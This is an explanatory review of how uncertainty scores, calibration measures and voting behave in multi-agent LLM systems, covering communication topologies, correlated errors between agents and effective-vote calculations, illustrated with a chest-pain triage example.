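# Estimating the reliability of multi-agent LLM systems: how communication topology and aggregation affect uncertainty scores

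## What a multi-agent system is and how an uncertainty score is judged

A multi-agent system built on large language models (LLMs) gives one task to several prompted copies of a model, or to several different models, and turns their outputs into a single answer. The agents may work separately and vote, argue over several rounds, or pass partial work from one to the next. Uncertainty quantification methods give an answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong. Most of these methods for LLMs come from work on one model answering one question, and Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most research still focuses on that case.

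A 58-year-old man has had chest pain for two hours, and his first heart tracing and first blood test are both normal. A hospital triage tool uses five agents to decide whether he should go home, stay for a second blood test, or go straight to the catheter laboratory. Three agents answer that he should stay, one would send him home, and one would send him to the laboratory. The tool returns "stay" with a confidence score, which determines what happens next. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule for uses such as clinical triage: the system may accept a high-confidence answer automatically and pass a low-confidence one to a person. The vote share for "stay" is 0.6, but that isn't necessarily the probability that "stay" is right.

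### Agents, runs and the record of who read what

An agent is a language model called with its own prompt, and often its own role, inside a larger system. Two agents can share the same underlying model. Huang and colleagues, for instance, create twenty agents by pairing each of four open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4) with five prompts, including ones for a bare answer, step-by-step reasoning, and a plan before the solution. A run is one complete execution of the system on one question. Models usually draw their words at random from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same system on the same question can produce different answers.

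The communication topology is the rule for which agents read whose output before answering. The execution graph is the record of one run. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents each output (a message, the result of a tool call, or a final answer) as a node, and draws an arrow from it to every later output that used it as context. An agent that speaks twice gets two nodes. Every arrow points forward in time, so the graph has no loops even when agents answer back and forth. The distinction between topology and graph matters for systems with no fixed topology. DyLAN, one of the two frameworks used in *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), changes the make-up of the team during a run, but each run still produces an execution graph.

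Huang and colleagues compare five topologies, which cover most of the designs in other papers. In an independent panel, often labeled "iid", every agent answers the question without reading the others' answers. In their two-round debate, the agents first answer independently, then each reads all the others' answers and may revise its own. Only the second-round answers count. In a chain, the agents answer in a random order, and each reads all the earlier answers before giving its own. In a hub-and-spokes system, all agents but one answer independently, and the remaining agent, the hub, reads their answers before giving its own. In a tree, the agents at the bottom answer independently, and each agent above them reads the two answers directly beneath it, up to a single root. All five topologies end with a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins. The hub and the root vote along with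 the other agents.

With fifteen agents, which fill every level of this tree (eight leaves, then four, two and one), the protocols imply the following graphs.

| Topology | What an agent has read from others before its final answer | Nodes | Arrows between different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent panel | Nothing | 15 | 0 |
| Debate, two rounds | The first answers of the 14 others | 30 | 210 |
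| Chain | Every earlier answer in the line | 15 | 105 |
| Hub and spokes | Hub: 14 answers; spokes: nothing | 15 | 14 |
| Tree | Leaves: nothing; every other agent: two answers | 15 | 14 |

The hub and the tree have the same number of arrows but arrange them differently. A spoke's mistake can reach only the hub, while a mistake by a leaf can travel three steps up the tree to the root.

Authors use these names differently. The sequential system of Liu and colleagues is also a chain, but its four agents have different jobs (planner, critic, refiner, solver), each reads only its immediate predecessor, and the solver's output is the team's answer. This arrangement has three arrows, whereas four agents under Huang and colleagues' rule would have six. Liu and colleagues' "hierarchical" system is a hub with three spokes, in which agents for code, mathematics and science report to a summariser that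 alone decides the answer. Results about "chains" or "hierarchies" therefore need to be reported with the protocol used.

### Six scores for a single model

Nearly every score for a team starts from a score for one model. Some of these are uncertainty scores, which are high when the answer is likely to be wrong, and others are confidence scores, which are high when it is likely to be right. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, add that an uncertainty score often applies to the question and describes how much the model's answers to it vary, while a confidence score applies to one particular answer. The two kinds can be compared by reversing the scale of one.

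A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The sequence log-probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the $T$ tokens it wrote:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The sum is never positive, and values nearer zero mean more confidence. Its negative is the uncertainty score that Li and colleagues, like many others, call maximum sequence probability (MSP).

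Length distorts this sum. Take a three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its MSP score is 1.02. An explanation of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores 2.11 and so looks twice as uncertain, although the model hesitated less at every step than it did over the last word of the short answer. Perplexity removes the crudest part of the effect by averaging over tokens before undoing the logarithm:

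$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log P(y\mid x)\right)$$

The short answer now gets 1.41 and the long one 1.11, which reverses their order. Neither number is the probability that the answer is correct. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses log-probabilities only as inputs to a further estimate, because a model can assign high likelihood to fluent but wrong text.

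Both scores concern the one answer that the model wrote. Predictive entropy concerns all the answers it might have written:

$$H(Y\mid x)=-\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\log P(y\mid x)\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P(y_m\mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice one draws $M$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_M$ and averages their negative log-probabilities, as on the right. Some authors, including Oh and colleagues in their tests, use "entropy" for a quantity that takes less compute to calculate: the spread of the next-token probabilities, averaged along a single text.

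A high entropy can mean that the question has several fair readings, or that the model does not know the answer. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. They separate the two using many plausible models. The average entropy within each model measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between models measures epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method fails for a deployed LLM because it is a single set of weights. With no other models to compare, the formula counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, including uncertainty that comes from the model's ignorance.

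Predictive entropy also counts wordings as if they were answers. Lin and colleagues' example is "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", three strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning first. In the version that Wang and Zhang describe, a second, smaller model tests each pair of answers for entailment, and two answers go into one group if each entails the other. If group $k$ holds a fraction $p_k$ of the samples, then

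$$U_{\mathrm{SE}}(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

Suppose one model answers the chest-pain question five times, and three answers mean "stay", one means "go home" and one means "catheter laboratory". The fractions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95. Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, even if that meaning were wrong, and five different meanings would give the maximum, 1.61. The same sum over the answers of five agents gives an entropy across the team.

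Stated confidence is the simplest score to obtain. The model is prompted to write a number after its answer, such as "Confidence: 0.78". Wang and Zhang list several refinements. The model can be prompted to reason before giving the number, or to give several candidate answers with a confidence for each. Hedges like "I am not very sure" can also be translated into a number, so the model doesn't have to state one. Their main reservation is that the number may reflect a way of speaking learned in training more than anything about the answer, and that it changes with the wording of the prompt.

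P(True) also relies on the model's judgement of its own work, but reads that judgement from a probability. After the model has answered, a second prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next token:

$$\mathrm{P(True)}=p(\text{"True"}\mid x,\,y,\,\text{"Is this answer true or false?"})$$

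*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) provided early evidence for this kind of self-evaluation. According to Lin and colleagues, it found that sufficiently large models, when suitably prompted, were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could assess the validity of their own claims. When token probabilities are unavailable, a rougher method described in Wang and Zhang's survey asks the model to reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure" and scores the reply 1, 0 or 0.5.

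Access to the model often settles the choice before accuracy comes into it.

| Score | What it needs from the model | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability (MSP) | Token probabilities of the written answer | None |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of the written answer | None |
| Predictive entropy | Token probabilities of several sampled answers | Several more generations |
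| Semantic entropy | Text of several sampled answers | Several more generations, plus the entailment test |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few more words |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One short extra call |

"White-box" methods use token probabilities or other internal signals, while "black-box" methods use only text. According to Oh and colleagues, most of the frontier models that developers use for hard agent tasks do not consistently provide output probabilities, so only semantic entropy and stated confidence can be used with these models. Repeated sampling works with any model, but Oh and colleagues consider it too expensive for long tasks with many turns.

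### Combining answers and combining scores

The word "aggregation" has two meanings in this literature, and a single paper may use both. Aggregating answers means combining several answers into one. For example, if three agents answer "stay", one answers "go home" and one answers "catheter laboratory", the plurality vote returns "stay". Aggregating scores means combining several uncertainty scores into one for the whole run.

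Suppose the three triage agents that answered "stay" have sequence log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.4 and −0.3, and the two dissenters have −1.5 and −1.1. Averaging over all nodes of the execution graph and reversing the sign, the form of aggregation that Li and colleagues favour, gives an uncertainty of 0.7. Averaging over the three winning agents alone would give 0.3. The dissenters' log-probabilities can therefore affect the score even though the vote discards their answers. Oh and colleagues show that other common choices also fit one scheme: the sum over all steps (here 3.5), the single most uncertain step (1.5), or a weighted average, which can put all the weight on the last step.

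A system can combine its agents' uncertainty scores without combining their answers. In Liu and colleagues' sequential team, the solver's text is the answer, so the agents don't vote, but the team still produces four outputs whose scores one can combine. Vote share, the fraction of agents that gave the winning answer, makes the two operations hard to tell apart because the same count picks the answer and supplies its confidence.

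### Judging a score

Testing an uncertainty score requires answers that have been marked right or wrong. For multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, a program can compare the answer with a key. Free-text answers are harder to mark, so Wang and Zhang use another language model, GPT-5.1, to compare each one with a reference answer and judge whether it is correct. Any marking errors by the model affect every figure below.

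Discrimination and calibration are separate measures of how good an uncertainty score is. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the confidence matches the observed rate of being right. For example, among all answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. If $c$ is the confidence and $Y=1$ means the answer is right, calibration requires $\Pr(Y=1\mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ that the score takes.

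The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a right answer picked at random has a higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c_i>c_j\mid Y_i=1,\,Y_j=0)+\tfrac12\Pr(c_i=c_j\mid Y_i=1,\,Y_j=0)$$

Suppose a system answers five questions with confidence 0.9 (right), 0.8 (right), 0.7 (wrong), 0.6 (right) and 0.3 (wrong). There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of these pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random confidence values give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For an uncertainty score, the AUROC is instead the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, and it is read the same way.

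Halving every confidence, to 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.15, doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is still 5/6. But if the staff using the triage tool had agreed to accept any answer above 0.5, they would have accepted four of the five answers before the halving and none after it. Fitting a new scale on marked answers, for example with the common method of Platt scaling, can correct this problem, but it cannot raise the AUROC if the new scale keeps the same order.

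Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With two bins divided at 0.5, the example's four upper answers have a mean confidence and an accuracy of 0.75, so they add nothing to the ECE. The lone answer at 0.3 was wrong and adds 0.3 × 1/5, for an ECE of 0.06. Halving the scores puts all five answers in the lower bin, where mean confidence is 0.33 and accuracy is 0.6, and raises the ECE to 0.27. With ten bins, the number Wang and Zhang use, the ECE is 0.34 before halving and 0.33 after, so the halved scores appear slightly better calibrated. Five answers are far too few for ten bins, but the weakness is general. Lin and colleagues note that the number of bins, and the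 choice between bins of equal width and bins of equal size, can change the ranking of methods.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-Y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the example is 0.158, or 0.260 after halving. It equals a calibration term, minus a term for how well the score separates easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. ECE measures only calibration, so it doesn't show whether the score separates the cases. A system that gives each of the five answers a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, since three of the five are right, and its ECE is zero, but its scores don't help in deciding which answers to trust. Its Brier score is 0.24, all of it from the accuracy term.

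ECE and the Brier score make sense only for numbers on a probability scale. Raw log-probabilities and entropies are not on that scale, so Huang and colleagues report only ranking measures for them unless a calibration step has first mapped them to probabilities. Lin and colleagues point out that ranking measures can also mislead. Longer texts accumulate more negative log-probability, so if a system also tends to fail on questions that lead to long answers, a score that measures little more than length can have a fairly high AUROC.

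The remaining two measures reflect the triage staff's decision about how many answers to accept. To compute AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, we rank the answers from most to least confident, accept them one by one, and record the accuracy of the accepted set each time. In the example, the curve runs 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 3/5, and AUARC is the average of these five values, 0.80. Because the curve always ends at the system's overall accuracy, a system that answers more questions correctly tends to get a higher AUARC even if its uncertainty score is worthless.

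The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, corrects for that. It compares the area $A$ for the score with the area for a random order and the area for an ideal order that puts every right answer first:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

A random order gives 0.6 on average and the ideal order gives 0.87, so the PRR is (0.803 − 0.6)/(0.87 − 0.6), or about 0.75. A useless score gets a PRR of about 0, a perfect one gets 1, and one that tends to rank wrong answers ahead of right ones gets less than 0.

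| Measure | Original confidences | All halved | 0.6 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| ECE, two bins (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ECE, ten bins (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.158 | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| AUARC (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| PRR (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

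Liu and colleagues use "AURC" for the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, where higher is better, but Lin and colleagues' survey uses it for the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate of the accepted answers against the share accepted.

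## Why a team is harder to score than a single model

The scores described so far assume one model and one answer. A team's answer is harder to score for four reasons. The final text doesn't show the exchange between agents that produced it. Agents tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same team may also take a different path on the same question from one run to the next. Finally, the usual way to measure the spread of answers is repeated sampling, which means running the whole team repeatedly, and each run already takes several times the compute of a single model.

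### What the final text leaves out

Suppose the triage tool is a chain of four agents, and the first one misreads when the patient's pain began. The others reason correctly from the wrong time, and the last one writes a clear recommendation to send him home. In the sequence log-probability of that recommendation, $\log P(y\mid x)$, $x$ now stands for the question plus the other agents' messages. A value near zero means that the answer is highly probable given those messages, and it can be just as near zero when the messages are wrong. Li and colleagues call this a structural mismatch, and in their tests the standard scores were worse at ranking a team's final answers than a single model's.

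Much can go wrong in a team of models before it produces its final text. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 execution traces from seven open-source frameworks, mostly on coding and mathematics tasks, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Six annotators read about 150 of the traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong without starting from fixed categories. Three annotators then refined the failure definitions until their labels agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human experts. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes.

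| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps 15.7%; not recognising that the task is finished 12.4%; disobeying the task's requirements 11.8%; losing context 2.8%; disobeying the agent's role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against the stated reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; assuming instead of asking 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
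| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly 9.1%; checking incompletely or not at all 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

The percentages add up to about 100, so they are best read as shares of all labelled failures. Counting by conversation gives much larger numbers, because one conversation can fail in several ways. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same definitions to teams of small models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B). Before extra training, 88.2% of conversations had design failures, 67.8% had coordination failures, and 58.8% had verification or termination failures.

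Many of these failures are not visible in the output. In one of Cemri and colleagues' cases, a team of programming agents delivered a chess program that compiled and passed review, although no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that wrong runs often finish without any hard error signal. The missing information may well be in the record. Among 1,430 traces in which agents mishandled evidence, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 300 in which a relevant result was available but the agents ignored it or did not share it. These findings do not establish how many failures an uncertainty score could catch. Cemri and colleagues computed no such scores, and they focused on failures that better system design might fix, so their counts understate plain errors by the model.

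### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of votes

Voting is the simplest protection against one agent's mistake, and the case for it goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of voters choose between two options, that each is right with probability $p>1/2$, and that they err independently. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_{\text{maj}}=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

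With $p=0.7$ this gives 0.78 for three voters and 0.95 for fifteen, and it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If $p$ is below one half, it approaches 0 instead.

Agents are independent if one agent's mistake on a question doesn't change the probability that another is mistaken. A panel can violate this condition even if no agent reads another's output. Two copies of a model sample their outputs separately, but a question that misleads one will probably mislead the other. The error correlation $\rho$ measures this tendency as the correlation between $X_i$ and $X_j$ over many questions, where $X_i=1$ if agent $i$ is right and 0 otherwise.

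Its effect on a vote follows from the variance of the share of agents that vote for the right answer, $\bar X$. That variance has $n$ terms for single agents and $n(n-1)$ terms for pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl[n\,p(1-p)+n(n-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)\Bigr]=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Independent agents would give $p(1-p)/n$. The effective number of votes is the number of independent agents whose vote share would vary as much as the actual panel's:

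$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from survey statistics, where it bears the name of Leslie Kish. However many agents one adds, $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

| Error correlation $\rho$ | Effective votes from 15 agents | Limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | None |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

It is tempting to read 2.9 effective votes as "as accurate as about three independent agents". The derivation doesn't support that. It concerns only the variance of the vote share, and the probability that the majority is right depends on the whole distribution. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) bridges the gap with an approximation that treats the vote share as normally distributed:

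$$P_{\text{maj}}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{p-1/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $p=0.7$ and 2.9 effective votes it gives 0.77. An exact calculation can give a quite different figure.

### Fifteen agents and a shared draw

Suppose 15 agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 70% of the time. With probability 0.3, they all copy a single answer, which is right with probability 0.7. Otherwise they answer independently. Any two agents are both right with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.553. Subtracting 0.7² and dividing by 0.7 × 0.3 gives a correlation of $\rho=0.3$, so the 15 agents provide about 2.9 effective votes.

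Now suppose that all 15 agree. The two ways this can happen have probabilities

$$\Pr(\text{all right})=0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.7^{15}=0.2133$$

$$\Pr(\text{all wrong})=0.3\times0.3+0.7\times0.3^{15}=0.0900$$

A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 0.2133/0.3033, or about 70%, the same as one agent's answer. If the agents were independent, the odds that it was right would be $(0.7/0.3)^{15}$, or about 330,000 to 1. The difference arises because almost every unanimous vote comes from the shared draw, in which case fifteen votes provide no more evidence than one.

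A single dissenter rules out copying, so the odds for independent agents apply to a 14–1 vote, and the majority is almost certainly right. A vote share of 14/15 therefore warrants far more confidence than a vote share of 1 (a unanimous vote), which warrants about as much as an 8–7 split.

Another kind of dependence can produce the same correlation with different consequences. Suppose the agents always answer independently, but the chance of being right varies from question to question, following a beta distribution with parameters 1.63 and 0.70. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, and $\rho$ is still 0.3. Some questions are now easy for every agent, and on others most agents are wrong.

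| | Independent agents | Shared draw | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each agent | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Effective votes | 15 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Majority is right | 95.0% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| Answer is right after a 15–0 vote | 99.9997% | 70.3% | 95.0% |
| Answer is right after a 14–1 vote | 99.998% | 99.998% | 88.4% |
| Answer is right after an 8–7 vote | 70.0% | 70.0% | 52.9% |

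The normal approximation is close when difficulty varies but about ten points too low for the shared draw. Under the shared draw, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, yet the majority is right more often. So knowing $\rho$ is not enough to turn a vote share into a probability.

Some evidence suggests that varying question difficulty can explain why repeated samples from one model agree on wrong answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) drew 32 votes at a time from each model and tested whether independent draws from a fixed preference for each question could reproduce the observed agreement on wrong answers. They could for five open-weight models on both benchmarks, but a family of frontier models showed agreement that these preferences did not explain.

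Adding agents does not cure either kind of dependence. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error that remains in an infinitely large panel when each agent's result depends partly on one hidden factor common to all:

$$P_{\text{error}}\to\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{\rho_h}}\right)$$

Here $\rho_h$ is the correlation between the agents' hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between their errors. With $p=0.7$ and $\rho_h=0.3$, a majority vote of infinitely many agents is still wrong 17% of the time.

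### Do different models make different mistakes?

Building the team from different models is the obvious way to make errors more independent, and several groups have measured how well it works when the models do not communicate. (Communication can add further correlation.) Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 12.7% for random choice.

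Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that keeps each model's distribution of wrong answers. But it compared GPT-4.1 with Claude on only 46 science questions, and with 12 shared errors, the excess agreement was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues' measure also leaves out how often two models fail together, so their 60% is not a value of $\rho$.

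Tempting wrong options alone are a less likely explanation for the regression results. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company or architecture had a larger effect than this difference in accuracy. Choosing models from different vendors is therefore a weak guarantee of independent errors, especially among the best models.

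Two later studies do estimate $\rho$, both using LLM judges, which are models that label a text or choose the better of two responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark where the better response in each pair is known.

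| Panel | Mean accuracy of one model | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models, seven families | 0.68 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.720 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.705 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.933 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.915 |

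The three frontier models come from three different companies but have the highest correlation in the table, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. They also form the most accurate panel. Adding weaker models raises the number of effective votes ($n_{\text{eff}}$) to 3.8 but does not make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues caution that $n_{\text{eff}}$ does not predict majority accuracy. They also found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

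The choice of questions may explain part of the correlation Kohli found. The sample deliberately includes many sentence pairs on which annotators disagree, and the label counted as correct is the majority view of 100 people. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models still provided only 2.7 effective votes. Changing the prompt wording or the sampling temperature made almost no difference, but asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

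For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, the accuracy of unanimous votes matters more than $\rho$. Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if errors were independent. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found higher error rates on medical questions. When panels agreed in the first round, before any discussion, their answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, 17.7% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, 22.3% on MedMCQA, and 79% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. A triage tool that automatically accepted unanimous answers would therefore have its highest error rate on the hardest cases.

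Some panels do much better. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six turned out to be marking errors. In the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption that led them to the same wrong answer. These figures are shares of all questions, while the medical figures are shares of unanimous votes only, so the two are not directly comparable. Even so, the range is wide enough that no fixed discount for unanimity will work everywhere, and the discount has to be estimated from marked answers to similar questions.

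Voting can still help when the voters are not independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers built on the same model but with different inputs, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote could not recover the right one.

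### A different path each time

In a team, random sampling can change how the agents interact as well as the answer. *Every Response Counts* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with the same agents, topology and question, the order of messages, the number of intermediate responses and the point at which an agent calls a tool may differ between runs. One framework the paper tests, AnyMac, chooses the next agent based on progress so far, so which agents take part can also change.

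This makes runs hard to compare. Suppose the triage tool reaches "stay" after four messages in one run and after nine in another, and every message has an uncertainty of 0.4. Adding the scores gives 1.6 and 3.6, so the longer run looks more than twice as uncertain. Averaging gives 0.4 both times. The semantic entropy of the two final answers is 0. None of these numbers measures the difference between the team's two routes, which Chen and colleagues treat as itself a sign of uncertainty.

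Comparing the full records instead of the final answers is also hard, because the entailment models behind semantic entropy work on pairs of sentences and a record can be far longer than their input limit. Chen and colleagues add that such a model can detect a contradiction but cannot distinguish a fact invented by one agent from a misunderstanding between two agents during a handoff.

### The cost of running the team again

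A team of $N$ agents that respond in each of $M$ rounds needs $N\times M$ model calls for one answer, so sampling $K$ complete runs needs $K\times N\times M$ calls. Li and colleagues' debate has three agents and three rounds, so one run takes 9 calls and five runs take 45. Their DyLAN team has four agents and three rounds, so one run takes 12 calls and five take 60. Computation grows faster than the number of calls because agents in a debate also read one another's messages. In each round after the first, three agents read 6 messages in total, and this number grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

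Li and colleagues timed their debate on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, with Llama 4 Scout. Methods that used one sample took 84 seconds per question, and methods that used five took 127 seconds. Five complete debates, run one after another, would take about seven minutes, so the five-sample methods presumably resampled only the final output. This saves time, but every new sample then starts from the same exchange. If an early message contains a mistake, all five final answers inherit it and may agree only for that reason.

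## How five communication topologies change votes and errors

An agent that reads another agent's answer may correct its own mistake or adopt the other agent's mistake. Huang and colleagues measured both effects by running the same agents on the same questions under five topologies: an independent panel, a two-round debate, a chain, a hub with spokes, and a tree. They ran the comparison to motivate a trained calibrator, but the results are also relevant to any score based on vote counts.

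### The same agents under five protocols

The agents are the twenty pairs of model and prompt described earlier. Besides the three prompts already mentioned, one asks the model for the general principle behind the question, and another asks it to recall similar problems. The agents answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks: TriviaQA (trivia), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MMLU-Pro (expert multiple choice with up to ten options), GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (23 kinds of reasoning task). Three runs per question and topology gave about 37,500 completed panels. The sampling temperature, length limit and final plurality vote were the same throughout, so the topologies differ mainly in what each agent reads. The tree also differs in size, with only 15 agents.

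As before, each debater reads every other debater's first answer, each agent in the chain reads all earlier answers, the hub reads every spoke's answer, and each agent above the leaves of the tree reads two answers. The table gives each protocol's estimated effect on error correlation. Two agents count as linked if one has read the other's answer, directly or through other agents.

| Topology | Answers read per agent, on average | Linked pairs | Change in error correlation (points) |
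|---|---|---|---|
| Independent panel | 0 | 0% | baseline |
| Hub and spokes | 0.95 | 10% | +1.2 |
| Tree | 0.93 | 32% | +6.8 |
| Debate | 19 | 100% | +11.8 |
| Chain | 9.5 | 100% | +17.9 |

### Which agents fail together

The last column comes from a linear regression on 4,325 pairs of agents. For each question, Huang and colleagues found the 20 most similar training questions and computed how strongly each pair's results correlated over them. They then combined these correlations for each topology and benchmark and fitted, in percentage points,

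$$\rho_{ij}=35.4+10.4\,F_{ij}+0.9\,R_{ij}+\beta_{\text{topology}}$$

where $F_{ij}=1$ if the two agents share a model family, $R_{ij}=1$ if they share a prompting style, and $\beta_{\text{topology}}$ is the value in the table. Two agents with different models and prompts that never communicate therefore have an estimated correlation of 0.35. Two Qwen agents with different prompts in a chain have one of about 0.64. Averaged over all pairs, the chain cuts the effective number of votes from about 2.4 to 1.7.

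Varying the prompts does little to make errors independent. Varying the model does more, but the chain topology has a larger effect than sharing a model does. The estimates hardly depend on panel size, since every coefficient changes by less than one point when the panel has ten agents instead of twenty.

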